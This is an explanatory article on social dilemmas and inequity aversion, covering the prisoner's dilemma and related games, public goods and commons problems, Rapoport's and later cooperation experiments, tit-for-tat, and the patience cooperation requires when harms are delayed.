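# Inequity aversion and the conflict between short-term individual gain and long-term collective interest in social dilemmas

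## What a social dilemma is

A social dilemma is a situation in which individually sensible choices leave everyone worse off than they could have been. Overfishing, traffic fumes, price wars and arms races are all examples. Often the selfish gain is immediate and the shared loss comes later. Since about 1950, psychologists, economists, sociologists and political scientists have studied social dilemmas, mostly by having people play simple games for money. People in these games cooperate more than they would if they were purely self-interested. One explanation is inequity aversion, a willingness to give up some of one's own payoff to make payoffs more equal.

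### Two students and a dollar

The sociologist Peter Kollock, who reviewed research on the subject in 1998, used a small classroom game. Two students each hold a dollar. Without knowing what the other will do, each either keeps the dollar or gives it to the other student, who then receives double. To give is to cooperate, that is, to serve the pair at a cost to oneself. To keep is to defect. Game theorists label the four possible payoffs T (for defecting alone), R (for mutual cooperation), P (for mutual defection) and S (for cooperating alone). In dollars, one student's payoffs are:

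| | The other gives | The other keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Give** | R = 2 | S = 0 |
| **Keep** | T = 3 | P = 1 |

If the other student gives, keeping brings $3 and giving brings $2. If the other student keeps, keeping brings $1 and giving brings nothing. Keeping pays a dollar more in both cases, which makes it a dominant choice, one that pays more whatever the others do. The second student faces the same payoffs, so both keep and each gets $1, even though each would have gotten $2 if both had given.

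Mutual keeping is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no one gains by changing only their own choice. A student who switches to giving while the other still keeps drops from 1 to 0. Mutual giving is not an equilibrium, because either student can go from 2 to 3 by switching to keeping. Both students would prefer mutual giving to mutual keeping, but neither can bring it about alone. In *Social Dilemmas*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1980) calls an outcome like mutual keeping a deficient equilibrium.

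Any two-person game with the ordering T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. Most accounts credit its discovery to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, who in early 1950 persuaded two colleagues to play such a game a hundred times. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story about prisoners to make the idea easier for an audience of psychologists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025), the argument for defection requires a player to know only their own four payoffs. The player need not know the other's payoffs or believe that the other is rational or selfish.

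The same entry shows that ordinary trade has this structure. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one; Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Each can hand over their cap or keep it. If each values their own cap at V and the other's at kV, with k > 1, then T = V + kV, R = kV, P = V and S = 0. Kollock's dollar game is the case V = 1, k = 2, so it has the same payoffs as an ordinary exchange in which either side can fail to deliver.

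### Individual and collective rationality

Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah ran experiments on the prisoner's dilemma at the University of Michigan in 1962–64, according to Kopelman's *Tit for Tat and Beyond*. Rapoport thought the game showed something wrong with the usual idea of rationality. In his essay *Prisoner's Dilemma*, two burglars sit in separate cells. If neither confesses, each serves one year. If both confess, each serves three. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the partner serves five. Confessing is dominant, meaning that each does better by confessing whatever the other does, so both confess. They are individually rational but not collectively rational, because both serve three years when they could have served one.

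Rapoport then lets the prisoners talk. They agree not to confess, but back in their cells they face the same dilemma over whether to keep the agreement. A prisoner who breaks it goes free if his partner keeps it, while one who keeps it gets five years if his partner breaks it. Rapoport argues that they could escape the dilemma through a combination of trustworthiness (keeping one's word) and trust (expecting the other to do so). Neither is enough alone, since even a trustworthy prisoner will confess in self-defence if he expects betrayal.

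One objection to appealing to collective rationality is that neither prisoner can choose it, since each controls only whether he himself confesses. Rapoport's reply, in effect, is to reject the premise that a rational choice is whatever seems to be in one's own interest. That may be right, but unselfishness alone does not remove the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the payoffs can represent any goals, and that members of a group who rationally pursue their goals individually may all do worse than if they had not. Two charities with different good causes can therefore face the same dilemma as two burglars. Concern for other people helps only if it changes how a person ranks the four outcomes.

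### Greed and fear

Trust and trustworthiness counter two different reasons for defecting. A student may keep the dollar to take advantage of a partner who gives, or to avoid being the only one who gives. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, a paper on cooperation among organisations, measures these motives as differences between payoffs. Greed is T − R, the extra gain from exploiting a cooperator. Fear is P − S, the extra loss from cooperating alone. The words refer only to payoffs, not to feelings. In the dollar game, both differences equal 1, as does R − P, the value of mutual cooperation.

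Greed and fear can be much larger relative to the value of cooperation. In Rapoport's example in *Prisoner's Dilemma*, two firms each set either a high or a low price. In millions of dollars, R is 1, P is −1, T is 10 and S is −10. Greed and fear are then 9 each, while the value of cooperation is only 2. The payoffs have the same ordering as in the classroom, but each firm's payoff depends far more on what the other firm does.

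Suppose the teacher adds two dollars to each student's payoff when both give. R rises to 4, above T, and the game becomes an Assurance game, with the ordering R > T > P > S. Many writers call it the Stag Hunt, as does *The strategy dynamics of collective systems*. The change removes greed as a motive, since nobody gains by exploiting a partner who gives, but a student who doubts the partner still has reason to keep. If p is the probability that the other gives, giving earns 4p dollars on average and keeping earns 3p + (1 − p), so giving is the better choice when p exceeds one half. Two students who each expect the other to keep will both keep, and each will have earned more than they would have by giving.

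Suppose instead that the teacher fines each student two dollars when both keep. P falls to −1, below S, and the game becomes Chicken, with the ordering T > R > S > P. Fear no longer gives them a reason to keep, because giving is now the better reply to a partner who keeps. Greed still does, because each would like to keep while the other gives.

| Game | T | R | P | S | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) | Equilibria |
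|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Both keep |
| Assurance | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | Both give, or both keep |
| Chicken | 3 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | One gives and the other keeps |

Chicken fits the term "social dilemma" a little awkwardly. In each of its listed equilibria one student does very well, so not everyone would prefer a different outcome. The difficulty is deciding which student gives. In a further equilibrium, each student gives with probability one half and expects 1 dollar, whereas mutual giving would bring each of them 2. Dawes uses a stricter definition that requires defection always to pay the individual more, which excludes both Chicken and Assurance. The wider definition is more convenient here because a person who dislikes inequality may face a prisoner's dilemma in money but something closer to an Assurance game in what they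 care about.

### From pairs to groups

Most real dilemmas involve more than two people, and Dawes doubts that pairs who play repeatedly are a good guide to them. In a pair, all the harm from a defection falls on one known person, who knows who defected and can retaliate in the next round. In a large group, the harm is spread thinly over many people, the defector may stay anonymous, and nobody can retaliate against one defector without hurting everyone else. Dawes's definition still applies to groups. Each person does better by defecting, however many others cooperate, yet everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect.

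Group dilemmas come in two main types. In a public goods dilemma, people give up something of their own to provide a good that everyone shares, such as clean air or national defence. Public goods are non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others. People who contributed nothing benefit too, so each person is tempted to let others contribute. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that self-interested members of a large group will therefore not act for their common interest, even when they all agree on what it is, unless someone coerces them or rewards each of them separately.

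In a commons dilemma, individuals deplete a shared resource, such as a fishery or a pasture, by taking from it, and each is tempted to take too much. The standard example comes from the ecologist Garrett Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), in which herdsmen each keep adding animals to an open pasture because the owner of an extra animal gets all the proceeds from it but shares the damage with everyone else.

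Dawes gave a numerical example of Hardin's pasture. Ten bulls graze on it, each weighing 1,000 pounds, and adding an eleventh would reduce the weight of every bull to 900 pounds. A herdsman who goes from one bull to two would then have 1,800 pounds of cattle, a gain of 800, but the total weight of the herd would fall from 10,000 pounds to 9,900. If the total had risen instead, the extra bull would have redistributed wealth from the other herdsmen to its owner without a loss to the group as a whole.

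Economists usually study public goods with a formula simple enough to put in front of experimental subjects. Each of n people has an endowment y and contributes some part of it, g. Person i then receives

payoff of i = y − gᵢ + a × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ), with 1/n < a < 1.

The number a is the marginal return, the amount each member of the group receives from one unit contributed by anybody. The dilemma arises because a is between 1/n and 1. A person who contributes a unit gets back only a, which is less than 1, but the group as a whole receives n × a, which is more than 1.

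Take four people with 20 tokens each and a = 0.4. A token given away returns 0.4 to the giver and 1.6 to the group. If each person contributes everything or nothing, the payoffs are:

| Number of others who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 20 |
| 1 | 16 | 28 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 |
| 3 | 32 | 44 |

A player always earns 12 tokens more by keeping than by contributing, so keeping is dominant, and in the only equilibrium all four end with their original 20. Full contribution would have given them 32 each. In the table, three contributors also do better alongside one free rider (24 each) than if nobody had contributed. The free rider finishes with 44, a lead of 20 tokens that someone who cares only about their own tokens will ignore.

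The dollar game is an instance of the same formula. With two people, an endowment of 3 and a = 2/3, the formula gives payoffs of 5, 4, 3 and 2, each two dollars more than Kollock's.

Some group dilemmas are not linear in this way. On a pasture, the reward for adding a cow is greatest when everyone else holds back, because the grass is then at its best. Leaving the pasture entirely unused is not ideal either, so cooperating means grazing fewer cows, not none. Other goods need a minimum number of contributors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a vote in which 25 people support a proposal that needs 13 votes to pass. Voting is worthwhile only for a supporter who expects exactly 12 others to vote, because with fewer the proposal fails anyway and with more it passes anyway. The reason to stay home when nobody else votes resembles the fear in an Assurance game, while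 the wish to be one of the 12 who can safely stay home is the greed in Chicken.

### Why cooperation is a puzzle

In the linear game, purely self-interested players would all contribute nothing, whatever the size of the group and however close a comes to 1. According to the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, Olson's argument soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

Many people cooperate even when defecting would pay them more. Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee had groups of eight make a single decision for real money. If all cooperated, each received 2.50 dollars, and if all defected, nobody received anything. Whatever the others did, a person made 8 dollars more by defecting than by cooperating. In groups that could not talk, 31 per cent of people cooperated, compared with 72 per cent in groups that could. There was no second round, so nobody could hope to be repaid later, and talking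 did not change the payoffs. Some of those who cooperated without talking may have misunderstood the game, but confusion is a poor explanation of why discussion more than doubled the rate of cooperation. The subjects also took the decision personally, and some asked to leave by the back door to avoid meeting the people who had double-crossed them.

Yuan, Spadaro and colleagues, in *Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?*, found that cooperation of this sort rose in American experiments between 1956 and 2017. Their analysis covered more than 500 studies and 63,000 participants, according to Big Think. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The changes in cooperation among strangers in China*, also found a rise, across 254 studies from 1999 to 2019. However, we can learn little from trends in averages about why people cooperate, which is the puzzle.

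Dawes distinguishes the money paid in an experiment from the utilities people act on, which reflect everything they care about. He remarks that few of us would choose 500 dollars for ourselves and nothing for a friend over 498 dollars each. Someone with such preferences can face a dilemma in dollars but not in utilities, and may sensibly cooperate. But if whatever a person chooses has the greater utility by definition, the idea can explain any choice, so cooperation and defection confirm it equally well. It becomes a theory only when someone specifies in advance what people value besides their own money, and how strongly, and the same preferences then account for their choices in more than one game.

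## What Rapoport's experiments found

Rapoport and Chammah had pairs play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly to find out what people do when individual and collective rationality conflict. In the main experiment in their book *Prisoner's Dilemma: A Study of Conflict and Cooperation* (1965), 70 pairs of male students each played a single game 300 times in a row. The partners could not talk to each other, but after every play they learned what both had chosen. At the end they received a fraction of a cent for each point. These pairs could see the payoff table throughout, while other pairs had to infer the payoffs from the results.

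Ten pairs played each of these seven games:

| Game | T | R | P | S | (R − P)/(T − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 10 | 9 | −1 | −10 | 0.5 |
| II | 10 | 1 | −9 | −10 | 0.5 |
| III | 10 | 1 | −1 | −10 | 0.1 |
| IV | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 0.5 |
| V | 50 | 1 | −1 | −50 | 0.02 |
| XI | 10 | 5 | −1 | −10 | 0.3 |
| XII | 10 | 1 | −5 | −10 | 0.3 |

The games vary one feature at a time. From III to XI to I, only the reward for mutual cooperation rises. From III to XII to II, only the payoff for mutual defection falls. From IV to III to V, a lone defector gains more and the exploited player loses more. In all seven games 2R is greater than T + S, so a pair earns more by always cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other.

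According to Keiffer and Deutsch's *The Effects of Strategy and Reward Structure on the Development of Cooperation*, Rapoport and his colleagues found that people cooperated more when R was higher, and less when T, P or the loss from cooperating alone was higher. In a single play, a selfish player would defect regardless of these differences. Over 300 plays, however, even a selfish player has a reason to consider them, because the player stands to lose R − P in each round if mutual cooperation breaks down.

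### The cooperation index

In 1967 Rapoport proposed a single number to predict how much people will cooperate in a given game, the index in the last column of the table:

K = (R − P)/(T − S).

The denominator is the sum of greed, fear and the value of mutual cooperation, so K is the value of mutual cooperation as a share of the whole range of payoffs. In the dollar game, K is (2 − 1)/(3 − 0), or 1/3. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same positive number or adding the same amount to each does not change K.

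Games I, II and IV all have an index (K) of 0.5, although their payoffs look very different. If the index is right, they should produce similar rates of cooperation, but Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner’s Dilemma*, point to several experiments in which games with the same K produced different rates. Because the index is a single number, it also cannot show whether greed or fear keeps people from cooperating.

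Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, tried to separate the effects of risk and temptation by combining 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants. Her measure of risk is (P − S)/P, the share of the mutual-defection payoff that a person loses by cooperating alone. Her measure of temptation is (T − R)/T, the gain from exploiting a cooperator as a share of the exploiter's payoff. In the dollar game, risk is 1 and temptation is 1/3. Mengel found that risk best explained differences in cooperation between one-shot games, while temptation best explained differences between games repeated a fixed number of times.

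The one-shot result depends on which games are included. Gächter and colleagues reanalysed the 73 games behind it, in which cooperation was about 2.6 percentage points lower for each 0.1 increase in risk. They then excluded games that were not strict prisoner's dilemmas and games in which players could have earned at least as much by taking turns defecting as by both cooperating. In the remaining 36 games, the difference was less than half a percentage point and no longer statistically significant. Any effect is harder to detect with half as many games, so this did not show that risk is unimportant.

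Gächter and colleagues then ran their own experiments with 1,993 participants. Their main design used eight games that independently varied risk, temptation and the relative gain from mutual cooperation, (R − P)/R. Among students, who played all eight without learning the results between games, cooperation ranged from 28 to 49 per cent. Risk made no clear difference. Temptation reduced cooperation among people who saw several games, but not among online workers who played only one. The gain from mutual cooperation affected cooperation in both designs. Since R − P is also the numerator of Rapoport's index, these results support his emphasis on it, at least for one-shot games. The experiments do not test Mengel's finding about repeated games.

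### How pairs settle into a pattern

In Rapoport and Chammah's experiments, the average rate of cooperation across many pairs declined at first, as players tried to establish cooperation and failed, then recovered if play went on long enough. Most pairs eventually settled into either lasting mutual cooperation or lasting mutual defection, which Rapoport called locking in, so the average described few of them. An average rate of 50 per cent, for example, could mean that half the pairs had locked in on cooperation and half on defection.

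To see how this happens, Rapoport and Chammah calculated how often a player cooperated after each of the four possible outcomes, and gave each probability a name:

| What happened on the last play | Probability of cooperating next |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | Trustworthiness |
| The player cooperated and the partner defected | Forgiveness |
| The player defected and the partner cooperated | Repentance |
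| Both defected | Trust |

The names imply more than the evidence supports, since each stands only for a frequency. A player may "repent" because he regrets having exploited his partner or because he expects retaliation.

Suppose two players choose independently, each with a trustworthiness of 0.95 and a trust of 0.05. After mutual cooperation, both cooperate again with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and after mutual defection, both defect again with the same probability. Each pattern therefore lasts about ten plays on average, and which comes first depends largely on luck in the early plays. Real pairs often stayed in one pattern for much longer, so their probabilities must have moved closer to 0 or 1 as they played.

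*War Hawks and Peace Doves*, a study by Pilisuk, Potter and colleagues on which Rapoport also worked, found the same split in a game with degrees of cooperation. Each player had 20 tokens and chose how many to turn from white to blue. A player's payoff was twice the number his partner turned minus the number he turned himself. If both turned all 20, each gained 20 units, but if one turned none while the other turned 20, the first gained 40 and the second lost 20. In half the sessions, the experimenters called the white tokens missiles and the blue ones factories. After 55 plays, 26 of the 64 pairs were cooperating almost completely, 17 were hardly cooperating at all, and 21 were in between.

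The researchers measured five traits, including self-acceptance, willingness to take risks and internationalism. None significantly distinguished the members of cooperative pairs from the others, although pairs in which both members tolerated ambiguity well were more likely to end up cooperating. One committed advocate of disarmament repeatedly rearmed at his partner's expense, explaining that the chance of a large gain was too great to resist. Pilisuk and colleagues pointed out that locking in makes personality a poor predictor of cooperation, because two people matched at random come to behave alike. The same person might have ended up cooperating with one partner and defecting with another.

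The long-run results of these early-1960s experiments have held up surprisingly well. Colman, Pulford and Krockow (2018), in *Persistent Cooperation and Gender Differences in Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, had people in the UK play 300 rounds by computer, and cooperation did not decline until the last few rounds. They also replicated Rapoport and Chammah's stranger finding that men paired with men cooperated almost twice as often as women paired with women. Mengel found no difference between the sexes on average, so the gap may be peculiar to long series with one partner, but nobody has explained it convincingly.

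### A known last round

According to standard game theory, players should defect in every round if they know how many rounds there will be. Suppose two students play the dollar game ten times. In the tenth round there is no future to consider, so keeping is dominant and both will keep. Nothing they do in round nine can change that, so both will keep in round nine too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. If both students follow this reasoning, called backward induction, each earns $10, when each would have earned $20 if both had always given.

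The argument requires a known last round. Without one, cooperation can be in a selfish player's interest if the game is likely enough to continue and the player cares enough about later payoffs. But Rapoport found that pairs often reached a tacit agreement to cooperate even when both knew how many rounds they would play. He took this as evidence that fully rigorous strategic reasoning can be a bad guide to action.

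A more conventional explanation is that backward induction requires each player to be confident that the other will follow it. The economist David Kreps and his colleagues showed that rational players may cooperate for most of a finite series if they think it likely enough that the partner is a conditional cooperator, here someone who cooperates until the other player defects. In the ten-round dollar game, keeping throughout against such a partner earns 3 + 9 × 1 = $12, while giving for nine rounds and keeping in the tenth earns 9 × 2 + 3 = $21. Against a partner who always keeps, giving once and then keeping earns $1 less than keeping throughout. If p is the probability that the partner is a conditional cooperator, and any other partner always keeps, starting by giving earns more on average when 9p > 1 − p, or when p is greater than one in ten.

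If everyone reasons like this, however, cooperation should gradually disappear as players gain experience. Players learn that partners defect in round ten, so they start defecting in round nine, and then in round eight. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) tested how far this goes by bringing the same people back on 20 consecutive weekdays to play up to 400 ten-round games, each with a new random partner. The payoffs were 7, 5, 3 and 1, which are the dollar game's payoffs doubled with one added, so K was again 1/3.

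For about a week the first defection came earlier and earlier, but then it stopped shifting. Of the 94 people who completed the experiment, 58 came to defect first in the late rounds. The other 36 were conditional cooperators, who kept cooperating for as long as their partner did, and from the second day on they earned significantly less than the rest. Nobody defected in 15 to 20 per cent of games, which is about what random pairing would produce if 40 per cent of people were conditional cooperators (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16). Mao and colleagues simulated how players learn and concluded that a large enough minority of conditional cooperators can keep the selfish majority cooperating indefinitely, because cooperating in the early rounds remains worthwhile for that majority.

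### Programmed partners

When two people play each other, each player's choices influence the other's. To isolate one player's responses, experimenters can secretly replace the other player with a fixed program. When the program always cooperated, roughly half of the subjects cooperated fully and roughly half exploited it throughout.

In 30 plays of the dollar game, a player whose partner always gives would earn $90 by always keeping and $60 by always giving. The subjects who returned the program's cooperation therefore gave up a good deal of money. This does not prove they were unselfish, since they did not know that the partner would never retaliate, but they could have tested for retaliation cheaply by defecting once.

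The most effective program was tit-for-tat, which cooperates on the first play and then copies the other player's previous move. Always keeping against it would earn $3 once and $1 in each of the other 29 plays, a total of $32, so exploitation no longer pays. Keiffer and Deutsch compared tit-for-tat with unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection, telling all subjects that they were playing another person. Tit-for-tat produced the most cooperation in most versions of the game, and unconditional defection the least. Their main comparison had only six participants or groups for each combination of program and game, but earlier experiments had given similar results. Subjects almost never realised that tit-for-tat was copying their last move.

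Tit-for-tat is a weaker incentive when it is unreliable. Suppose a program copies the subject's last move with probability q and does the opposite otherwise. In the dollar game, giving costs $1 now and raises the chance that the program gives next time by 2q − 1, for an expected gain of 2 × (2q − 1) dollars. Giving pays only if q is above three quarters, so a small change in q could switch a selfish player from always defecting to always cooperating. *Response to Partial Tit-for-Tat Strategies* describes an experiment with two probabilistic programs, in which cooperation varied in the direction expected of self-interested players. But a hint about the program made subjects cooperate more even when cooperating did not pay.

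People also respond to how a game is presented. The dollar game can be presented as a choice between taking $1 for oneself and giving the other player $2, or as a choice between $1 for each player and taking $2 for oneself while the other loses $1. Both versions give the same four payoffs once both players' choices are added up. The psychologist Dean Pruitt tried three such presentations of one prisoner's dilemma. Keiffer and Deutsch report that two of them produced more cooperation than the ordinary payoff table and one produced less. Keiffer and Deutsch also found differences between presentations. These differences are a problem for any theory in which people, selfish or not, care only about how much each player ends up with.

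### Tit-for-tat in Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod replaced human players with computer programs. He invited scholars to submit programs that would each play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against all the others. Rapoport submitted tit-for-tat, which was only four lines long, and it came first among 14 entries. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament, with an uncertain number of rounds so that programs could not plan for the last one. Tit-for-tat won again, this time among 62 entries.

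It did so without outscoring any opponent. A player can get ahead only by defecting more often than the partner, and tit-for-tat never defects until the partner has done so. It therefore either draws or loses by the margin of one unanswered defection. Over 200 rounds of the dollar game against a program that always keeps, tit-for-tat would earn $199 to its opponent's $202. But two programs that always keep would earn only $200 each, while two tit-for-tat players would earn $400 each. Programs designed to beat their opponents lowered one another's totals.

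Rapoport warned against reading too much into tit-for-tat's victory. He pointed out that it won mostly because two other programs, which Axelrod called kingmakers, allowed it to collect many points. He also didn't think the result was a reason to adopt an eye for an eye as a rule of life. Kopelman also describes a 2015 reanalysis by Amnon Rapoport, Darryl Seale and Andrew Coleman, which found that tit-for-tat's success depended on the design of the tournament, the payoffs and how Axelrod measured success.

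Mistakes are a more basic problem. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the partner retaliates in the next round, just as the first player returns to cooperating. The first then retaliates in turn, and they alternate until another mistake occurs. In the dollar game their average falls from $2 a round to $1.50. A second mistake may restore mutual cooperation, but it is equally likely to lead to mutual defection. If each intended move goes wrong with probability e, the chance that a player cooperates in round t is

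½ × [1 + (1 − 2e)^t].

However rare mistakes are, this eventually falls to one half.

People seem to allow for mistakes. Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014), in *Who cooperates in repeated games*, analysed an experiment in which the computer reversed one move in eight. With that error rate, cooperation between two tit-for-tat players would fall from 88 per cent in the first round to 55 per cent in the eighth. But when cooperation was valuable, many subjects waited for more than one defection before retaliating, and this leniency earned them high payoffs.

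### Patient, reciprocal or averse to inequality

The choices in these experiments fit several motives. A player who cooperates after mutual cooperation but defects after being exploited may be patient and selfish, defecting to deter exploitation and protect a profitable arrangement. He may want to return kindness for kindness and harm for harm. Or he may dislike unequal payoffs, and so wish neither to get ahead of a cooperative partner nor to fall behind a selfish one. All three motives would produce high trustworthiness and low forgiveness in Rapoport's terms, and repentance could be explained in similar ways.

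Dreber and colleagues also asked the 278 subjects in their repeated game to divide money with a stranger. Those who gave more also cooperated more in the game, but only in the version where permanent defection was the sole equilibrium. Generosity did not predict cooperation in the version where cooperating could be in a selfish player's interest. Most subjects said they cooperated mainly to maximise their own long-term payoff, and a standard model of inequity aversion explained their strategies no better than the pursuit of money did. Giving to a passive stranger is an imperfect measure of how someone feels about a partner who can exploit them, but these results still make patience the natural first explanation for much of the cooperation in long series.

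Patience less easily explains the resilient cooperators in Mao and colleagues' study. They still cooperated in the tenth round, when their partner could no longer reward them, and did so for weeks although it cost them money. Reciprocity and inequity aversion could each account for this, but a symmetric prisoner's dilemma is poorly suited to telling them apart, because matching a partner's cooperation or defection both reciprocates it and keeps the payoffs equal. To separate the two motives, an experimenter needs a game in which reciprocating and equalising the payoffs require different choices.

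## When the gain comes now and the harm later

In the dollar game, a student who keeps the dollar harms the partner at once, and the partner knows it. A fisher who takes too many fish has a full boat today, but the others may not notice the damage for years. In an intertemporal social dilemma like this one, defecting benefits the individual most in the short run, while the harm to the group builds up over time. Delay makes cooperation harder because people give less weight to later losses and may not connect a loss with the act that caused it. The loss may also fall on people who had no part in the decision.

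### Traps and fences

The usual terms, "social trap" and "social fence", come from John Platt's *Social Traps* (1973). Platt and his University of Michigan colleagues, the economist John Cross and the game theorist Mel Guyer, started from B. F. Skinner's view that consequences within a few seconds shape behaviour more than later ones. In a social trap, people get a benefit now and bear a shared cost later, as when they overfish. In a social fence, an immediate cost keeps people from doing something that would bring a shared benefit later.

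Platt applied the same idea to people acting alone. A smoker is in a trap, and someone who cannot bring himself to save for old age is behind a fence. Delay and conflict with other people are therefore separate problems, although many real dilemmas combine them.

In 1983 the psychologists David Messick and Marilynn Brewer classified traps and fences by whether the group suffers at once or later. Van Lange, Joireman and colleagues (2013), in *The psychology of social dilemmas*, illustrate the four cases:

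| | The group suffers now | The group suffers later |
|---|---|---|
| **Trap (taking too much)** | Commuters drive to work and cause traffic jams | Fishers catch all they can and the stock collapses |
| **Fence (giving too little)** | Residents do not pay for a fireworks show and the town cancels it | Employees do only what their job requires and the company's culture decays |

In this classification a trap need not involve delay. The commons dilemma is the typical trap and the public goods dilemma the typical fence.

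### One extra catch

Suppose five fishers share a stock of 100 fish. After each season the remaining fish double in number, up to a limit of 100. If each fisher takes 10 a season, 50 fish remain and the stock returns to 100, so they can go on forever. Now suppose one fisher takes 20 in the first season. After that, everyone takes 10 a season until there are too few fish, and then they share what is left equally.

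| Season | Stock at the start | Deviator's catch | Catch of each other fisher | Fish left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| 2 | 80 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| 3 | 60 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 and later | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Catching 10 extra fish once destroys the fishery, because those fish would have bred. The shortfall in the stock doubles each season, from 20 to 40 to 80.

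The deviator gains 10 fish in season one, loses 6 in season four and loses 10 in every later season. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the discount factor δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that a person gives to a payoff one period later. If δ is 0.9, a fish next season is worth 0.9 of a fish now, and a fish the season after is worth 0.81. A loss of 10 in every season from the fifth onwards amounts to 10δ⁴/(1 − δ), so the extra catch pays the deviator if

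10 > 6δ³ + 10δ⁴/(1 − δ).

This is true when δ is below about 0.70. The five fishers together also gain 10 in the first season, but their later losses are five times as large. The extra catch harms the group if

10 < 30δ³ + 50δ⁴/(1 − δ),

which is true when δ is above 0.50. Between these two values, taking the extra fish is good for the deviator and bad for the group, because the other four bear most of the loss. At δ = 0.6, for example, the deviator comes out about 5.5 fish ahead, while the others lose about 18 between them. If δ is below 0.50, even a sole owner of the whole fishery would take the extra fish, so the cause would be impatience and not a conflict between the fishers.

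Even fishers with a δ above 0.70 may gain from overfishing, because the calculation assumes that nobody reacts to the falling stock. If the fishers notice in season two that only 80 fish are left, they can restore the stock by taking 6 each for one season. Because everyone shares the repair, the deviator gains 10 fish and loses only 4, and so comes out ahead however patient they are. The group still loses 20 fish in season two for the 10 it gained in season one.

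Patience also fails to protect the stock if each fisher expects the others to take as much as they can. Suppose a boat can hold 20 fish and each fisher expects the other four to fill theirs. A fish left in the water becomes two, but the fisher who left it can expect to catch only a fifth of them next season, or 0.4 of a fish. Everyone therefore takes 20 and the stock is gone after one season, whatever the value of δ. At δ = 0.6, each fisher gets 20 fish, whereas if everyone had taken 10 every season, each fisher's catch would have been worth 10/(1 − 0.6) = 25.

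### How much patience cooperation needs

The fishers' only penalty for defecting is the decline of the stock. In a repeated dollar game, a partner can also retaliate. Suppose two students play with no known last round, so that backward induction cannot get started. Each gives until the other keeps, and from then on keeps forever, a strategy known as grim trigger. A student who always gives earns $2 in every round, which is worth 2/(1 − δ). A student who keeps earns $3 once and $1 in every later round, which is worth 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Giving is at least as good if

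2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 1/2.

For any prisoner's dilemma, the condition is

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The numerator is greed, and the denominator is greed plus R − P, the amount the defector loses in each later round. Two of Rapoport's games have the same cooperation index of 0.5, but game I requires a δ of only 0.09, while game II requires 0.47. Inequity aversion can lower the patience needed, because a person who dislikes being ahead of a cooperative partner gains less from defecting.

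In this formula, δ can also stand for the probability that the game continues. If the chance of another round is always 0.75, a selfish player who does not discount should behave like someone with a δ of 0.75 in a game that never ends.

Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but not certain. If each student expects the other always to keep, both will keep, no matter how patient they are.

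### Large groups and hidden defections

A larger group does not necessarily need more patience. In the four-person public goods game described earlier, T is 44, R is 32 and P is 20, so the threshold is again (44 − 32)/(44 − 20) = 1/2. But this assumes that all four notice a single defection and stop contributing for good.

Such a threat becomes less practical as the group grows. Suppose each member intends to contribute but fails one time in twenty. A group of four gets through a round without a lapse 81 per cent of the time, while a group of forty does so only 13 per cent of the time. Under permanent retaliation, the larger group's cooperation would almost certainly collapse within a few rounds. The members could agree to overlook a single lapse, but then a single deliberate defection would also go unpunished.

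Hidden actions weaken the threat even between two people. If a student in the dollar game notices a defection with probability q, the partner gains $1 by defecting and loses, on average, only q times the value of future cooperation. The threshold becomes 1/(1 + q), which is 1/2 when defection is always noticed, 2/3 when it is noticed half the time, and 0.91 when it is noticed one time in ten.

Slow detection has a similar effect. The longer the harm stays hidden, the more patient people have to be for retaliation to deter them. Suppose a student learns of the partner's defections only after d rounds. The partner can take an extra dollar in each of those rounds before losing a dollar in every later one. Cooperation requires δ^d to be at least 1/2, so with a ten-round delay, δ must be at least 0.93.

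Wolitzky's (2022) survey of the theory, *Cooperation in Large Societies*, likewise emphasises what people can find out about each other and which punishments are feasible. In theory, strangers who keep changing partners could cooperate for fear that a defection will spread through the population and eventually come back to them. Duffy and Ochs (2008), in *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, compared fixed pairs with randomly matched players and found evidence against this.

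### What people do when the game may continue

Experimenters can control how much the future matters by setting the probability of another round. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) combines data on 2,415 subjects from 15 papers. The subjects played several games in succession, usually with different partners.

In the first game, 51 per cent of subjects cooperated in the first round when cooperation could be an equilibrium for selfish players, compared with 34 per cent when it could not. By the seventh game the rates were 49 and 14 per cent, so experience mainly taught people to defect when cooperation could not be an equilibrium. In Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, people also cooperated more when the end was random than when they knew the number of rounds, even though the games had the same expected length.

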